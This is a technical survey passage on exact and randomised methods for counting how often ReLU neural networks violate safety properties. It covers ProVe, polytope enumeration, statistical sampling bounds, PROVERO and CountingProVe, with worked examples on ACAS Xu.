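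The method includes a precision ε to guarantee that the splitting ends. In a robot navigation task, the researchers set ε to the precision of the distance sensor. In the published matrices, ε also creates a small gap between the halves. If an input ranges from a to b with midpoint m, the lower half ends at m − εb and the upper half begins at m + εb. When b is positive, the values between these points, including m, belong to neither half. The gap is negligible for a large cell but not for one whose width is close to ε, so the missing volume lies mostly near the boundary.

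It is less clear how ProVe treats cells still undecided at precision ε. The 2021 pseudocode adds a cell to the violation rate only if the cell is proved violating, which would make the rate too low. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues describe ProVe as over-approximating the unsafe region, which would require counting undecided cells as violating. They call ProVe "ε-complete", meaning that it settles a question only down to the chosen precision.

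The 2021 paper compares ProVe with Neurify, an earlier verifier, on 15 ACAS Xu properties. The average times add up to 1,163 seconds for ProVe and 25,527 seconds for Neurify, a 22-fold difference. Three quarters of Neurify's total comes from φ2. On the other 14 properties combined, ProVe is about 7.5 times faster, though it was slower on four of them, by margins ranging from slight to large. ProVe's average for φ2 was under six minutes, whereas its faster successor needed hours to compute violation rates for the same property. The 2021 times may therefore come from yes-or-no checks or a coarser ε, so they are not good evidence of how long a full count takes.

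ProVe splits the region into labelled cells, so it also produces a map of the violations. The researchers considered a simple robot-arm controller that searches the list of violating cells before each movement. At the low violation rates of their trained networks, the search took less than 0.01 seconds, about the time the arm needs for one step. At a violation rate of about 12%, it took 1.02 seconds, which would delay the robot.

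### ProVe_SLR: tighter bounds for each cell

Interval arithmetic is fast but ignores how the units' outputs depend on each other. In the running example, take the cell where x1 lies between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.4. Every input in this cell violates the property, because x1 is always above 3/4. The first unit's output lies between 0.4 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.4, so interval arithmetic puts y between 0.4 and 1.4. Because this range includes allowed values, ProVe would have to split the cell.

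Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, addressed this with a linear relaxation. Their version of ProVe, called ProVe_SLR (for "symbolic linear relaxation"), describes each unit's limits as linear functions of the inputs. If a unit's sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the method uses

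u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For the second unit in the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.4, so its output is at least 2/3 · (x1 + x2 − 1). Adding the first unit, which is always on in this cell, gives

y ≥ 5/3 · x1 − 1/3 · x2 − 2/3

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.8, 0.4), where it equals about 0.533. This is above 1/2, so the method proves, without another split, that the whole cell violates the property.

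The tighter bounds need more memory. For a network with k inputs whose largest layer has m units, interval arithmetic stores 2m numbers per cell, while the relaxation stores 2mk. For ACAS Xu, that is 500 numbers instead of 100. ProVe_SLR gives each cell its own thread on the graphics processor and keeps the linear functions in its fast shared memory, which limits how many threads can run at once. The program also had to write partial results to disk, which the researchers give as the main reason for the long running times.

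They tested ProVe_SLR on three ACAS Xu networks and four robot navigation networks, using a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti:

| Network | Inputs | Violation rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4.3, φ2 | 5 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| ACAS Xu 4.9, φ2 | 5 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| ACAS Xu 5.8, φ2 | 5 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min |
| Navigation 1 | 9 | 27.98% | 3 h 46 min |
| Navigation 2 | 9 | 20.88% | 4 h 20 min |
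| Navigation 3 | 9 | 25.62% | 3 h 12 min |
| Larger navigation network | 13 | 22.13% | 5 h 41 min |

An exact counter with plain interval arithmetic and no parallel processing did not finish any of these within 24 hours. The paper reports an average time saving of 64.3% on ACAS Xu, but this counts each unfinished run as 24 hours, so the true saving is larger.

The number of inputs alone is a poor guide to how long a count will take. Counting was generally faster on the navigation networks than on ACAS Xu, even though they have more inputs. One likely reason is that their regions are narrow in most directions. In the example property for the nine-input networks, seven inputs vary by 0.05 or less and the other two vary from 0.2 to 1. The navigation networks also have two hidden layers, compared with six for ACAS Xu, and bounds usually become looser with each layer.

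The published algorithm continues until no undecided cells remain, but in exact arithmetic a slanted boundary would always leave some undecided. Some limit on cell size or numerical precision must therefore have ended the runs, and the rates are exact only up to that limit. The pseudocode also adds the size of the output range to the violation rate when it should add the size of the input cell. This appears to be a misprint, since all three ACAS Xu rates lie within the intervals that Marzari and colleagues had obtained for the same networks with their randomised method.

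Marzari and colleagues also estimate how long a naive count would take for a network with five inputs. They assume 12 splits per input and get 5 × 2^12 cells, which would take about 28 hours at five seconds each. But halving each of five inputs 12 times produces (2^12)^5 = 2^60 cells, or about 10^18. Even a single boundary across the region would pass through roughly 2^48 of them, about 280 trillion. A faster graphics processor can reduce the time per cell, but there would still be too many cells for an exact count at that resolution.

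## Exact counting by listing activation patterns

Splitting the region into boxes never finishes along a slanted boundary. An exact counter can avoid this by cutting the region where the network's activation pattern changes. The violating part of each piece then has flat sides, so a program can calculate its volume exactly.

### Why each pattern gives a polytope

An activation pattern lists which ReLU units are on and which are off for a given input, and the network is linear on all inputs that share a pattern. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate that linear function by setting the weights and bias of every off unit to zero, then combining the layers into a single set of weights and biases.

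The pattern also determines where this linear function applies. Each unit's sum must be positive if the unit is on, and zero or less if it is off. These conditions are linear inequalities in the input, even in later layers, because the pattern fixes the state of every earlier unit. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, such as a convex polygon in two dimensions.

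The property adds more inequalities of the same kind. For φ2 on an ACAS Xu network, there are 300 for the hidden units, 10 for the limits of the five inputs, and 4 that make "clear of conflict" the highest score. Each pattern's violating inputs therefore form a polytope with at most 314 sides. For some properties, a single list of inequalities cannot describe the violations. If "clear of conflict" had to be the lowest score, for example, a violation would mean that at least one of the other four scores was lower. The counter could instead measure the safe inputs, which do form one polytope per pattern, and subtract their volume from the total.

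Every input has exactly one pattern, so the violating volume is a sum with no double counting:

violating volume = Σ over patterns p of vol{ x in the region : x has pattern p and N(x) is forbidden }

This relies on a clear rule for units whose sum is exactly zero. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, by Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), treats such a unit as off. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023) uses strict inequalities for both states, which leaves out inputs where a sum is zero. The difference usually affects only the creases, which have no volume. But if a unit in a later layer has a bias of zero and receives only zeros across a whole piece of the region, its sum is zero throughout that piece. With strict inequalities, the piece would belong to no pattern, and the count would miss any violations in it.

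### The four patterns of the running example

The running example has two hidden units and therefore four possible patterns, all of which occur in the unit square:

| x1 − x2 unit | x1 + x2 − 1 unit | Output y | Violating when | Corners of the violating piece | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | never | none | 0 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 | x2 < x1 − 1/2 | (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 1/4) | 1/16 |
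| off | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | x2 > 3/2 − x1 | (1/2, 1), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 1/16 |
| on | on | 2·x1 − 1 | x1 > 3/4 | (3/4, 1/4), (1, 0), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 3/16 |

Each triangle has a base of 1/2 and a height of 1/4, so its area is 1/16. The piece with both units on is a trapezium. Its parallel sides have lengths 1/2 and 1 and are 1/4 apart, which gives an area of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The total is 1/16 + 1/16 + 3/16 = 5/16, or 31.25%, the value that the grid rates approached earlier.

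### Finding the patterns that occur

In larger networks, most patterns are impossible because their inequalities contradict each other. For example, if one unit is on only when x1 > 0.6 and another only when x1 < 0.4, no input switches both on. Counting requires a way to list the patterns that occur without trying every combination.

One way is to ask a solver for them one at a time. Serra and colleagues used a mixed-integer linear model, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, to make the first exact counts of the linear pieces in trained networks. In a standard model of this kind, each unit has a variable z that equals 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's sum s lies between a negative number L and a positive number U, four constraints force its output h to equal ReLU(s):

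h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ U·z, h ≤ s − L·(1 − z)

When the solver returns a pattern, the counter adds a constraint, called a cut, that requires at least one unit to differ from that pattern. In the running example, the cut z1 + z2 ≤ 1 rules out the pattern with both units on. If the model also requires a forbidden output, the solver returns the three patterns that contain violations, and a fourth call confirms that there are no more. Each cut removes a whole polytope, so the process ends even on a continuous region, where blocking single inputs would not.

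Symbolic execution, a technique from software testing, finds patterns by treating the network as a program. Each ReLU unit becomes an if-statement that checks whether the unit's sum is positive. A symbolic execution tool runs the program with symbols in place of numbers, follows both branches of each if-statement, and drops any branch whose conditions contradict each other. *NeuroSPF*, by Usman, Noller and colleagues (2021), describes a tool that translates a trained network into Java so that an existing symbolic execution tool can analyse it.

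Reachability methods pass a whole set of inputs through the network. At each unit, the program checks whether the sum is positive for some inputs in the current set and negative for others. If so, the program splits the set in two and continues with both parts. Many tools store the parts as star sets, which describe the values in a layer as linear functions of a list of variables, with inequalities that the variables must satisfy. If the variables are the original inputs, each final set also gives the polytope to measure. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) sped up this kind of exact analysis on the ACAS Xu benchmarks, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. Exact preimage methods start with the forbidden outputs and work back to the inputs, splitting on the state of each unit.

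Xu and colleagues instead move from one polytope to its neighbours. They reverse one of a polytope's inequalities and use a linear program to check whether any input satisfies the new list. If one does, another polytope lies across that boundary. In the running example, both units are on in the right triangle. Reversing one of its inequalities leads to the top triangle and reversing the other leads to the bottom triangle. From there, the search reaches the left triangle. In a deeper network, changing the state of an early unit changes the inequalities of all later units, so the algorithm searches one layer at a time. Xu and colleagues prove that it visits every polytope in the region.

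### SpaceScanner

SpaceScanner, which Converse, Filieri and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks*, uses ordinary inputs to find patterns and can stop before it has found them all. It adapts probabilistic symbolic execution, which estimates how likely a program is to reach a given event by measuring the inputs that lead there. Pasareanu, in *SafeDNN*, a presentation on the NASA project of that name, outlines the method:

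1. Run the network on a concrete input and record the activation pattern in a tree.
2. If the pattern is already in the tree, reject the input, since it adds no information.
3. Otherwise, collect the pattern's inequalities, add the conditions for the output of interest, and compute the volume of the resulting polytope.
4. Stop when the analysis has reached a chosen coverage of the input region, number of patterns or percentage of rejected inputs.

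The patterns found so far give bounds on the violation rate. If they cover a share a of the region, and a share v of the region is known to violate the property, then the rate is at least v. It is at most v + (1 − a), which it would reach if every input outside those patterns were violating. The table applies this to five inputs in the running example:

| Input | Units on | Share covered | Violating share found | Bounds on the violation rate |
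|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | both | 1/4 | 3/16 | 18.75% to 93.75% |
| (0.6, 0.5) | both (rejected) | 1/4 | 3/16 | 18.75% to 93.75% |
| (0.3, 0.6) | neither | 1/2 | 3/16 | 18.75% to 68.75% |
| (0.6, 0.1) | only x1 − x2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 25% to 50% |
| (0.5, 0.9) | only x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 | 5/16 | exactly 31.25% |

The bounds are certain as long as the volumes are correct, even though the inputs may be random. An unlucky choice of inputs only makes the bounds wider. If the inputs are uniformly random, a pattern that fills one millionth of the region takes about a million draws to find on average, but missing it widens the bounds by only one millionth.

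Converse and colleagues applied SpaceScanner to network 1.1 of ACAS Xu. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), which repeated the experiment with its own tool, reports that the study used 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory. Only the distance and direction to the intruder could vary, each by up to 5% of its full range. SpaceScanner bounded the probability of each of the five advisories for every reference input, which makes 125 problems. Each problem took 33 minutes on average, which newer tools have cut to seconds.

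The network was highly robust when it advised "clear of conflict", but more sensitive to small changes when it advised "weak left", "strong left" or "strong right". Pasareanu reports that a statistical analysis gave comparable results but missed some cases in which the probability of a wrong advisory was above zero. The experiment varied two inputs, so each polytope was a polygon, whose area is easy to calculate. It therefore doesn't show that the method could count violations of φ2, where all five inputs vary.

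### How many patterns occur

A network with n hidden units has 2^n patterns on paper. For the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90. Geometry rules out most of them when there are few inputs. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space with a flat boundary, and n such boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For two boundaries in two dimensions, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which the running example reaches. In a deeper network, each later layer can divide every existing piece again, and multiplying the limits for the layers gives an upper bound for the whole network.

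The table compares these limits with measured counts for three kinds of small network. The first two rows describe networks that Xu and colleagues trained on two-dimensional data. The third describes the networks of VCAS, another aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) compares exact and approximate preimages for the VCAS networks.

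| Hidden units | Varying inputs | Patterns on paper | Geometric limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in one layer | 2 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 91 |
| 10, then 5 | 2 | 32,768 | 896 | 41 |
| 21 in one layer | 3 | 2,097,152 | 1,562 | 131 on average, in the preimage of one advisory |

For ACAS Xu, the same calculation gives a limit of about 2 × 10^38 when all five inputs vary and about 4 × 10^18 when only two vary, as in the SpaceScanner study. The number of patterns that actually occur must be far lower on many benchmark regions, or exact analysis of these networks would never finish.

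The geometric limit rules out no patterns if a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, because the sum above then equals 2^n. Serra and colleagues counted the pieces of digit classifiers with two hidden layers and only 22 units in total. Images of handwritten digits have hundreds of pixels, so geometry alone excludes very little. The order of the layers also matters, because a narrow layer near the input limits how finely later layers can divide the space. If the first layer has a single unit, all later boundaries are parallel.

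Researchers disagree somewhat about how far exact listing can go, partly because the amount of work depends on the network and region as well as the number of units. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) says a parallel algorithm can find all the polytopes of networks with thousands of units, but that most modern networks have at least ten times as many units. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, considers counting with mixed-integer models impractical for large networks because solvers generally count solutions one by one. Approximate counting is about ten times faster, but it gives only the number of patterns, and calculating a violation rate also requires the volume of each violating polytope.

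### Measuring each polytope

A program can calculate a polytope's volume exactly by cutting it into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A simplex with corners v0, v1, …, vd has volume |det(v1 − v0, …, vd − v0)| / d!. For the triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0) and (3/4, 1/4), the determinant is 1/8 and the area is 1/16. The number of simplices can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and computing the volume of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate volumes by drawing N random points from a box around the polytope and multiplying the box's volume by the share of points that land inside the polytope. With 10,000 points from the whole unit square, the estimate of the triangle's area has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. Drawing the points from the smallest box around the triangle reduces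 the error to 0.06 percentage points.

If the volumes are estimated by sampling, the total is no longer sound, because any of the estimates could be too high or too low. It can be probably sound if the counter calculates a confidence interval for each volume and divides the permitted chance of failure among them. But a developer who accepts this kind of guarantee could get it with less computation by running the network on random inputs and counting the violations. Listing the patterns first still provides an exact map, since every input in a listed polytope violates the property, and it allows more accurate estimates for very small pieces. The same distinction applies to approximate preimages. Marzari and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper on preimage bounds that existing methods produce polytopes that certainly lie inside the preimage but rely on sampling to estimate how much of it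 they cover.

### Patterns or boxes

In the running example, listing patterns is clearly better than splitting boxes. The sides of the polytopes follow the slanted boundary, so four patterns are enough to decide the whole square, while box splitting always leaves some cells undecided.

However, patterns can divide the region more finely than the count requires. The box where x1 is above 3/4 and x2 is at most 1/2 contains parts of two patterns, but every input in it violates the property, so the box-splitting algorithm counted the whole box without separating the patterns. In a larger network, a single box may contain thousands of patterns that all give safe outputs. A good bound can prove the whole box safe at once, while a full listing has to visit every pattern. Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches by using linear relaxations to find polytopes that can span several patterns.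 On the VCAS networks, their approximations use 12 polytopes on average, compared with 131 for the exact preimages.

Boxes are also much easier to measure. The volume of a box is the product of its side lengths, and its probability is easy to calculate for many non-uniform input distributions. Boetius and colleagues give this as a reason for splitting on inputs in their tool. Today's best decision verifiers split on units, which creates irregular pieces that take a lot of computation to integrate over.

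Listing patterns is the better choice when a developer needs an exact rate, the inputs are few, and only a small number of units change state within the region. If k units can change state, there are at most 2^k patterns, however many units the network has, so the method suits small controllers and narrow regions of larger networks. Boxes are better for a larger network with few inputs, if the developer can accept a small undecided volume. Neither method is practical for an image classifier when hundreds of pixels vary, because there are too many boxes to check and the polytopes have too many dimensions to measure exactly.

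## What plain random sampling establishes

Random sampling avoids the boxes and polytopes that make exact counting impractical when there are many inputs. A developer draws inputs uniformly from the region, runs the network on each, and reports the share that violate the property. This takes a few lines of code and no access to the network's weights, so a more complicated randomised counter is worth using only if it offers something that plain sampling doesn't.

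### How many runs an estimate needs

Each run is like tossing a biased coin that lands on "violating" with probability p, the violation rate. After n independent runs with k violations, the estimate is k/n. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is wrong by ε or more:

P(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·e^(−2nε²)

If δ is the chance of failure that the developer will accept, setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the number of runs:

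n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.01 and n is 26,492. The formula doesn't include the network's number of inputs or units, so an image classifier needs as many runs as the two-input running example. Halving ε, however, quadruples n.

Each violating draw is a counterexample, so a single one proves that the answer is SAT. Isolated points don't show the full extent of the violating set, although some later methods sample inside cells to map it.

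### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a rate near 50%, and gives needlessly wide intervals when violations are rare. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution instead. Its lower end is the rate at which k or more violations in n runs would have a probability of exactly δ/2. Its upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would have that probability. Software can calculate both from quantiles of the beta distribution:

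lower end = B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1), upper end = B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k)

The lower end is 0 when k is 0, and the upper end is 1 when k equals n. The table compares the two methods at 99% confidence. The first row shows a typical result for the running example, whose true rate is 31.25%. The last row shows a result a developer could expect for φ2 on ACAS Xu network 4.3, for which ProVe_SLR took almost nine hours to calculate a rate of 1.43%.

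| Runs | Violations | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 312 | 26.1% to 36.3% | 27.5% to 35.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 0% to 1.66% | 0.003% to 0.11% |
| 26,492 | 379 | 0.43% to 2.43% | 1.25% to 1.63% |

The last interval is 0.38 percentage points wide, whereas CountingProVe took about four hours to produce one 2.83 points wide for the same property.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, recommend Clopper-Pearson for estimating any probability from simulations. They calculate that an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's formula and at most 9,701 with Clopper-Pearson.

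They also warn against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which can be wrong much more often than its confidence level implies. Suppose the running example forbade outputs above 0.999, which gives a violation rate of 0.05%. About 61% of samples of 1,000 inputs would contain no violations. For those samples, the textbook formula would estimate a standard error of zero and return an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

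### When no run violates the property

If the violation rate is p, the chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A developer who wants to rule out rates of p or more can set this chance equal to δ and solve for n:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs at 95% | Clean runs at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

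This is a one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, with all of δ assigned to the upper end. It needs far fewer runs than Hoeffding's formula to rule out small violation rates, but it no longer applies if even one run violates the property. The developer can't discard that sample and keep drawing new ones until one has no violations, because each new sample is another chance to pass by luck.

No number of clean runs proves that the rate is zero, because for any finite n, some positive rate is small enough that n clean runs would be unsurprising. Even a rate of zero would not establish UNSAT, since a nonempty set of violating inputs can have zero volume.

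The same calculation applies to the largest output in a sample. After 4,603 runs, a developer can say with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region produces a larger output. However, this kind of guarantee doesn't limit how much larger those outputs are, as Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) point out in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*.

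### What the confidence refers to

A trained network's violation rate is a fixed number, and only the sampled inputs are random. "99% confidence" therefore describes how often the procedure would give a correct interval if it were repeated with fresh inputs. It doesn't mean that 99% of inputs are safe, or that this network has a 99% chance of meeting the stated limit.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 networks with 4,603 runs each and approves those with no violations as having a violation rate below 0.1%. If 990 of the 1,000 have a rate of exactly 0.1% and the other ten never violate the property, about ten of the 990 will pass by luck, and the other ten will all pass. Roughly half of the approved networks would then miss the limit, even though the test has only a 1% chance of wrongly approving any given network. To calculate the chance that an approved network meets the limit, the developer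 would need to know how common networks that meet it were before testing.

The stated confidence also applies to only one interval. If a developer calculates a separate 99% interval for each of the 36 ACAS Xu networks on which Katz and colleagues tested φ2, and each interval has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 30%. Dividing δ by 36 keeps that chance to at most 1% and raises Hoeffding's sample size only from 26,492 to 44,410 runs per network.

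Recalculating the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough causes a similar problem. The width depends on the violations seen so far, so this rule tends to stop on unrepresentative samples. Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten statistical model checkers that let users specify a precision for probabilities used a sound method by default. The simplest solution is to fix n in advance. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies this method to systems that change state over time.

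Even a correct procedure can't give a certain bound, because after any number of random runs on a continuous region there is still some chance that the sample was badly unrepresentative. Boetius and colleagues argue that guaranteed bounds are preferable to confidence intervals in high-risk applications. Whether the difference matters in practice depends on δ, the allowed probability that the bound is wrong. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only about four times as many runs.

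### PROVERO and the threshold question

A developer may only need to know whether the violation rate is below some limit. PROVERO, an early tool from several of the researchers behind NPAQ, answers this question by sampling. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, define its guarantee with a threshold θ, a tolerance η and a permitted chance of failure δ:

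- If the rate is at most θ, PROVERO returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ.
- If the rate is above θ + η, PROVERO returns "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

Either answer is acceptable when the rate is between θ and θ + η, so a "Yes" rules out only rates above θ + η. In one of the main experiments, θ was 0.01% and η was 0.1%, so a "Yes" meant that the rate was at most 0.11%, eleven times the threshold.

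PROVERO saves runs by trying easier questions first. To distinguish rates of at most θ1 from rates above θ2, it uses

N = (√(3·θ1) + √(2·θ2))² / (θ2 − θ1)² · ln(1/δ)

At 99% confidence, distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 10.1% takes about 4.6 million runs, but distinguishing 10.1% from 55% takes only about 60. PROVERO therefore starts with pairs of rates that are far apart, on either side of the threshold, and halves the gap until a test is decisive. To keep the total chance of failure below δ, it divides δ by the largest number of tests it might need. For a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1% and a true rate of 30%, the researchers report that PROVERO needs 4,246 runs.

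PROVERO was tested on 33 classifiers of handwritten digits and five large image classifiers, the biggest with about 50 million hidden units. The question was how many slightly altered versions of an image the network misclassifies. PROVERO finished within 10 minutes per image on the digit networks and within about 33 minutes on the large ones, and gave a definite answer in more than 95% of cases. ERAN, a conventional verifier, timed out on all the large networks. On the digit networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once the alterations exceeded a certain size. However, a proof from ERAN would establish that no altered image is misclassified, which is a much stronger claim.

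PROVERO's efficiency is less impressive than the paper suggests. At a tolerance of 0.1%, it used up to 687 times fewer runs than a baseline of about 55 million, but that baseline comes from a loose bound. Hoeffding's formula would require only about 10.6 million. A simpler test also needs fewer runs than PROVERO used on the digit networks, where it averaged 80,424. With θ at 0.01% and η at 0.1%, a developer could make 10,600 runs and answer "Yes" if at most four violate the property. By the exact binomial distribution, this test meets both guarantees at 99%. PROVERO's adaptive approach helps most when the violation rate is far from the threshold.

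The proof also has a gap. It uses an inequality that holds only when the error is not much larger than the rate itself, and PROVERO's widest tests break this condition. Suppose θ and η are both 0.1% and δ is 1%. As published, the first test uses about 16 runs, and a single violation produces a "No". A network with a rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 1.6% chance of failing at this step, more than the guarantee allows, so the tool is slightly too strict. The limit on wrong "Yes" answers, which matters more for safety, relies on a different inequality that holds.

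*SAVER* (2024) extends the approach with a toolbox that checks whether a network's output stays in a safe set with at least a chosen probability. If it doesn't, the toolbox finds how far the set would have to expand to reach that probability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical tests of this kind for AI regulation because they scale to modern networks and don't require access to the networks' internals. It also notes that the results depend on the distribution the inputs are drawn from.

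### Absolute and relative error

Hoeffding's formula controls the absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true violation rate. An absolute error of one percentage point is small if the true rate is 30%, but it makes the estimate useless if the true rate is one in a million. For rare violations, the relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the true rate, is usually more informative.

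The relative error is typically about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of violations in the sample. At a rate of one in a million, 10 million runs produce about ten violations and a typical error of 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a matching rule, that a probability near 10^−r requires about 10^(r+2) samples. A developer would need roughly 27 million runs to come within 50% of the true rate with 99% confidence. That would take more than 22 hours at the 0.003 seconds per run that Baluta and colleagues report for their large image classifiers.

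The developer can't fix this number in advance because it depends on the unknown rate, and if the rate is zero, no number is enough. The earlier argument against fast deterministic approximations of the count also applies to fast randomised methods that guarantee a small relative error on every network.

Rare-event methods can often do much better than plain sampling by approaching the violating set in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, score each input by how close it comes to a violation and keep the top tenth of the sample. They refill the sample with copies of these inputs, move the copies by random steps that keep their scores above the current cut-off, and repeat. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by about a tenth, so a rate of one in a million takes about six stages. On a small network that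 violates 172 properties, this method found violations of all of them, while 10 billion plain draws per property missed eight. The random steps leave the sampled inputs partly dependent on each other, which can bias the estimate, and the method has no guaranteed error limit. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, added a limit on the chance of wrongly certifying a network, but it holds exactly only as the number of random steps grows without bound. More recent methods use the network's gradients to guide the search, as in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), or look for rare behaviour in language models, as in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026).

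## CountingProVe: random halving with a one-sided guarantee

Plain sampling is the baseline for CountingProVe, a more elaborate randomised counter that Marzari and colleagues introduced in the paper that named the counting problem. CountingProVe cuts the input region down at random until an exact counter can handle what remains, then scales the result back up to give a lower bound on the violation rate that is correct with a chosen probability. It produced the intervals quoted earlier for the five-input networks and for ACAS Xu.

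### The algorithm

One run works as follows:

1. Start with the whole input region as the current cell.
2. Draw random inputs from the cell and keep up to m that violate the property.
3. Pick one of the network's inputs, taking each in turn, and cut the cell at the median value of that input among the violating ones.
4. Toss a fair coin to decide which side of the cut to keep, and discard the other side.
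5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until an exact counter can finish the cell within a short time limit. Call the number of cuts s.
6. Count exactly in the remaining cell. If the cell fills a share v of the original region and has a violation rate of r, the run's estimate is 2^(s−β) · v · r.

The product v · r is the violating volume left in the cell, as a share of the whole region. If each cut halves the violating volume, doubling this product s times restores the original share. The factor 2^−β, where β is a small positive number, lowers each estimate slightly as a safety margin. CountingProVe makes t runs and returns the smallest estimate. Each run must start again from the full region, but the published pseudocode omits this step.

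If step 2 finds no violating inputs, the algorithm cuts at random. Step 6 can use any of the exact counters described earlier, and Marzari and colleagues use ProVe.

The method adapts SampleCount, an algorithm for counting the solutions of Boolean formulas that Gomes, Hoffmann and colleagues presented in *From Sampling to Model Counting* in 2007. An older technique sampled solutions, measured how many of them set a given variable to true, and used that share to scale up the count for a simpler formula. A biased sample could make the result badly wrong, and on one formula it was about nine million times the true count. SampleCount uses the sample only to choose a variable that is true in about half of the solutions, then sets that variable by a coin toss and always multiplies the simpler formula's count by two.

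### One cut on the running example

The violating set of the running example has an area of 5/16. Half of it lies to the left of the line x1 = 27/32 and half to the right, so this is the median cut. The table compares it with a cut through the middle of the square, leaving out the factor 2^−β:

| Cut | Side kept | Share of the square kept | Violation rate there | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 27/32 | left | 27/32 | 5/27 | 5/16 |
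| x1 = 27/32 | right | 5/32 | 1 | 5/16 |
| x1 = 1/2 | left | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 = 1/2 | right | 1/2 | 5/8 | 5/8 |

With the median cut, either side gives the correct answer. A second cut at x2 = 1/2 would also split the left side's violating volume in half, so the estimate would stay at 5/16.

The cut at x1 = 1/2 gives an estimate of 0 if a run keeps the left side and 5/8 if it keeps the right. The mean of the two, 5/16, is correct, but CountingProVe returns the smallest estimate from all its runs. A single run that keeps the left side therefore reduces the result to 0, which is a valid but useless lower bound. With seven runs, the chance of this is above 99%.

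A sample median only approximates the true median, so each cut introduces an error, and the errors compound. If a cut splits the violating volume 51% to 49%, the estimate becomes 2% too high or 2% too low, depending on which side is kept. Taking the minimum over several runs then selects the run whose errors lowered the estimate most. Gomes and colleagues showed how severe these errors can be when they chose variables at random instead of looking for balanced ones. Over 1,800 runs, the running average was usually well below the true count, but it jumped suddenly when two runs returned more than 100 times that count.

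### Why the lower bound is probably sound

The proof holds wherever the cuts fall. Let p be the true violation rate, and suppose for now that every run makes exactly s cuts.

1. A violating input lies on one side of each cut, and a fair coin picks the side. The input therefore survives one cut with probability 1/2 and all s cuts with probability 2^−s.
2. On average, the remaining cell contains a violating volume of 2^−s · p, as a share of the region.
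3. The run multiplies this volume by 2^(s−β), so its estimate is 2^−β · p on average.
4. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. For a run to reach p, its estimate must be 2^β times the average, so the probability is at most 2^−β.
5. The smallest of t estimates exceeds p only if every one of them does. The runs are independent, so the probability is at most 2^(−βt).

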